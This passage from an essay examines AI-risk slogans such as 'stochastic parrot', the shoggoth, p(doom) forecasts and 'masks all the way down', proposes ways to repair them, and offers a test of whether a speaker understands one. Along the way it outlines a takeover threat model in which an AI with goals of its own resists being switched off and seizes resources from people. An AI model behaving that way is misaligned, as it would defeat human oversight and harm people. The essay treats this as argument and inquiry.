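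*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* also dealt with the emissions from training large models, the biases in their training text and the languages they serve badly (Lynch, 2022), but its slogan leaves these out. The slogan also adds the image of a bird. Bender herself thinks the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, is a better source for the metaphor than the noun, because real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives. Robert Farrow, one of her interviewers, worried that the image suggests a model has a parrot's awareness of the world. The shoggoth has a similar fault, since drawing a creature suggests a single mind whether or not the artist intended one.

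Bender says that people deeply invested in AI treated "stochastic parrot" as a caricature of the argument and took it as an insult, and that some then turned it on other people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to the phrase by tweeting "i am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender answers by returning to the argument in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*. She says people do reuse one another's phrases, but they do so because the phrases mean something to them and they intend to communicate.

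A supporter can also use "it's just a stochastic parrot" to end a discussion. The phrase fits any output, so it doesn't help predict what a model will fail to do. It also dates from a time when language models were used differently. Bender recalls that in late 2020 she and her co-authors thought they were taking a risk, because most people then used language models inside larger systems, for example to choose the likeliest of several transcriptions of a recording, and seldom to write text. Developers have since added training that rewards correct answers, so predicting the likely next word in human text no longer fully explains what these systems produce. Someone who still uses the phrase should be able to say whether anything found inside a network, such as a pattern that separates true statements from false ones, could count as a reference to meaning. If only an intention to communicate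 would count, the disagreement is about what "meaning" is, and better test scores won't settle it.

### Ways to repair a slogan

One remedy is to label the image, as the February 2023 version of the shoggoth does with the stages of training. But labels help only people who understand them, and "Unsupervised Learning" can also be repeated without being understood. Plainer labels might read "learned to continue any text", "learned to answer like an assistant" and "learned which answers people prefer". Another could read "nobody knows whether this creature has goals of its own". Labels can still be cropped out of a picture, and a soft toy has none.

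The remedy for a probability is to state the event, the deadline and the condition. Harford's invented forecast that Ruritania "may soon be facing a currency crisis" sounds authoritative but defines neither "soon" nor "crisis". A complete p(doom) might be "if governments don't regulate AI, I think there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone by the end of 2036". A calendar date should be harder to misquote than Hubinger's "within the next decade", which reporters turned into "this decade". A complete forecast lets two people find out whether they disagree, but it doesn't give the reasons, so Talking Points Memo's question about where the number comes from still applies.

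A phrase can include the reason without getting longer. The atoms sentence has 25 words. "Nobody can yet be sure of making an AI want what we want, and a powerful one could take what it needs from us" has 24, and from it a newcomer could state step 1, half of step 3 (instrumental convergence) and step 4. But it is much duller. If distinctive ideas are easier to remember, people will keep repeating the atoms sentence, so the practical solution may be to say it first and give the reason straight after.

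The last remedy is a different image, Robert_AIZI's pile of masks. It removes the single alien mind that the shoggoth implies, and it fits the experiments in which harmful behaviour came from another persona. But research hasn't settled whether there are only masks. If longer training on tasks did produce an agent with goals of its own, people who pictured only masks would not be looking for it. Like the shoggoth, the pile also leaves out resources, shutdown and human resistance. And people can repeat "it's masks all the way down" without knowing what in the network a mask corresponds to.

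Adding the reason behind a slogan helps newcomers most, because they learned the phrase without it. A precise forecast is more useful to people who already know the argument and want to compare their views. Changing the image makes sense when it adds something false, but the new image needs an explanation as much as the old one did.

### A test for any slogan

Two questions show whether somebody is using a slogan as a password:

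1. Can you state the steps that the slogan leaves out?
2. What evidence would count against it?

The first works best as a request to explain how something would happen. In experiments by Philip Fernbach, Todd Rogers, Craig Fox and Steven Sloman, people who had to explain in detail how a policy would work became less sure that they understood it, and their views became more moderate. Listing reasons for their preference did not have these effects, according to the abstract quoted in Kling's *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. So "how would a system trained to help people come to harm them?" is a better question than "why are you worried about AI?" The content of the answer is what matters, and a loss of confidence is a poor guide because explaining an unrelated subject can also cause one.

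To answer the first question, someone who quotes the atoms sentence has to explain why the AI's makers failed to give it any concern for people, why greater intelligence wouldn't correct this, why it would resist being switched off, and how it could win. "Because machines have no feelings" is a wrong answer, since an AI would not need feelings to protect people if that were its goal.

A good answer to the second question names something researchers could observe. For example, step 1 would be less plausible if developers could predict from a system's training how it will behave in unfamiliar situations, and their predictions stayed accurate as systems grew more capable. Evidence that AI systems care slightly about people, and still do after further training, would count against "nor does it love you". "Nothing, because by the time we found out we'd be dead" is a bad answer, since step 1 makes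 claims about training that people can check beforehand.

Someone who dismisses the sentence as science fiction should also be able to say which step is false and what would change their mind. Thorstad does the first by naming step 3 and explaining why usefulness alone doesn't lead to power-seeking.

Failing the test is not evidence for or against the slogan, and a person can pass it and still be wrong. A person can also memorise the four steps as a longer password. Yudkowsky makes this point about physics, where a student may write down the equation for heat flow without using it to predict a thermometer's reading. The question about evidence is harder to answer from memory.
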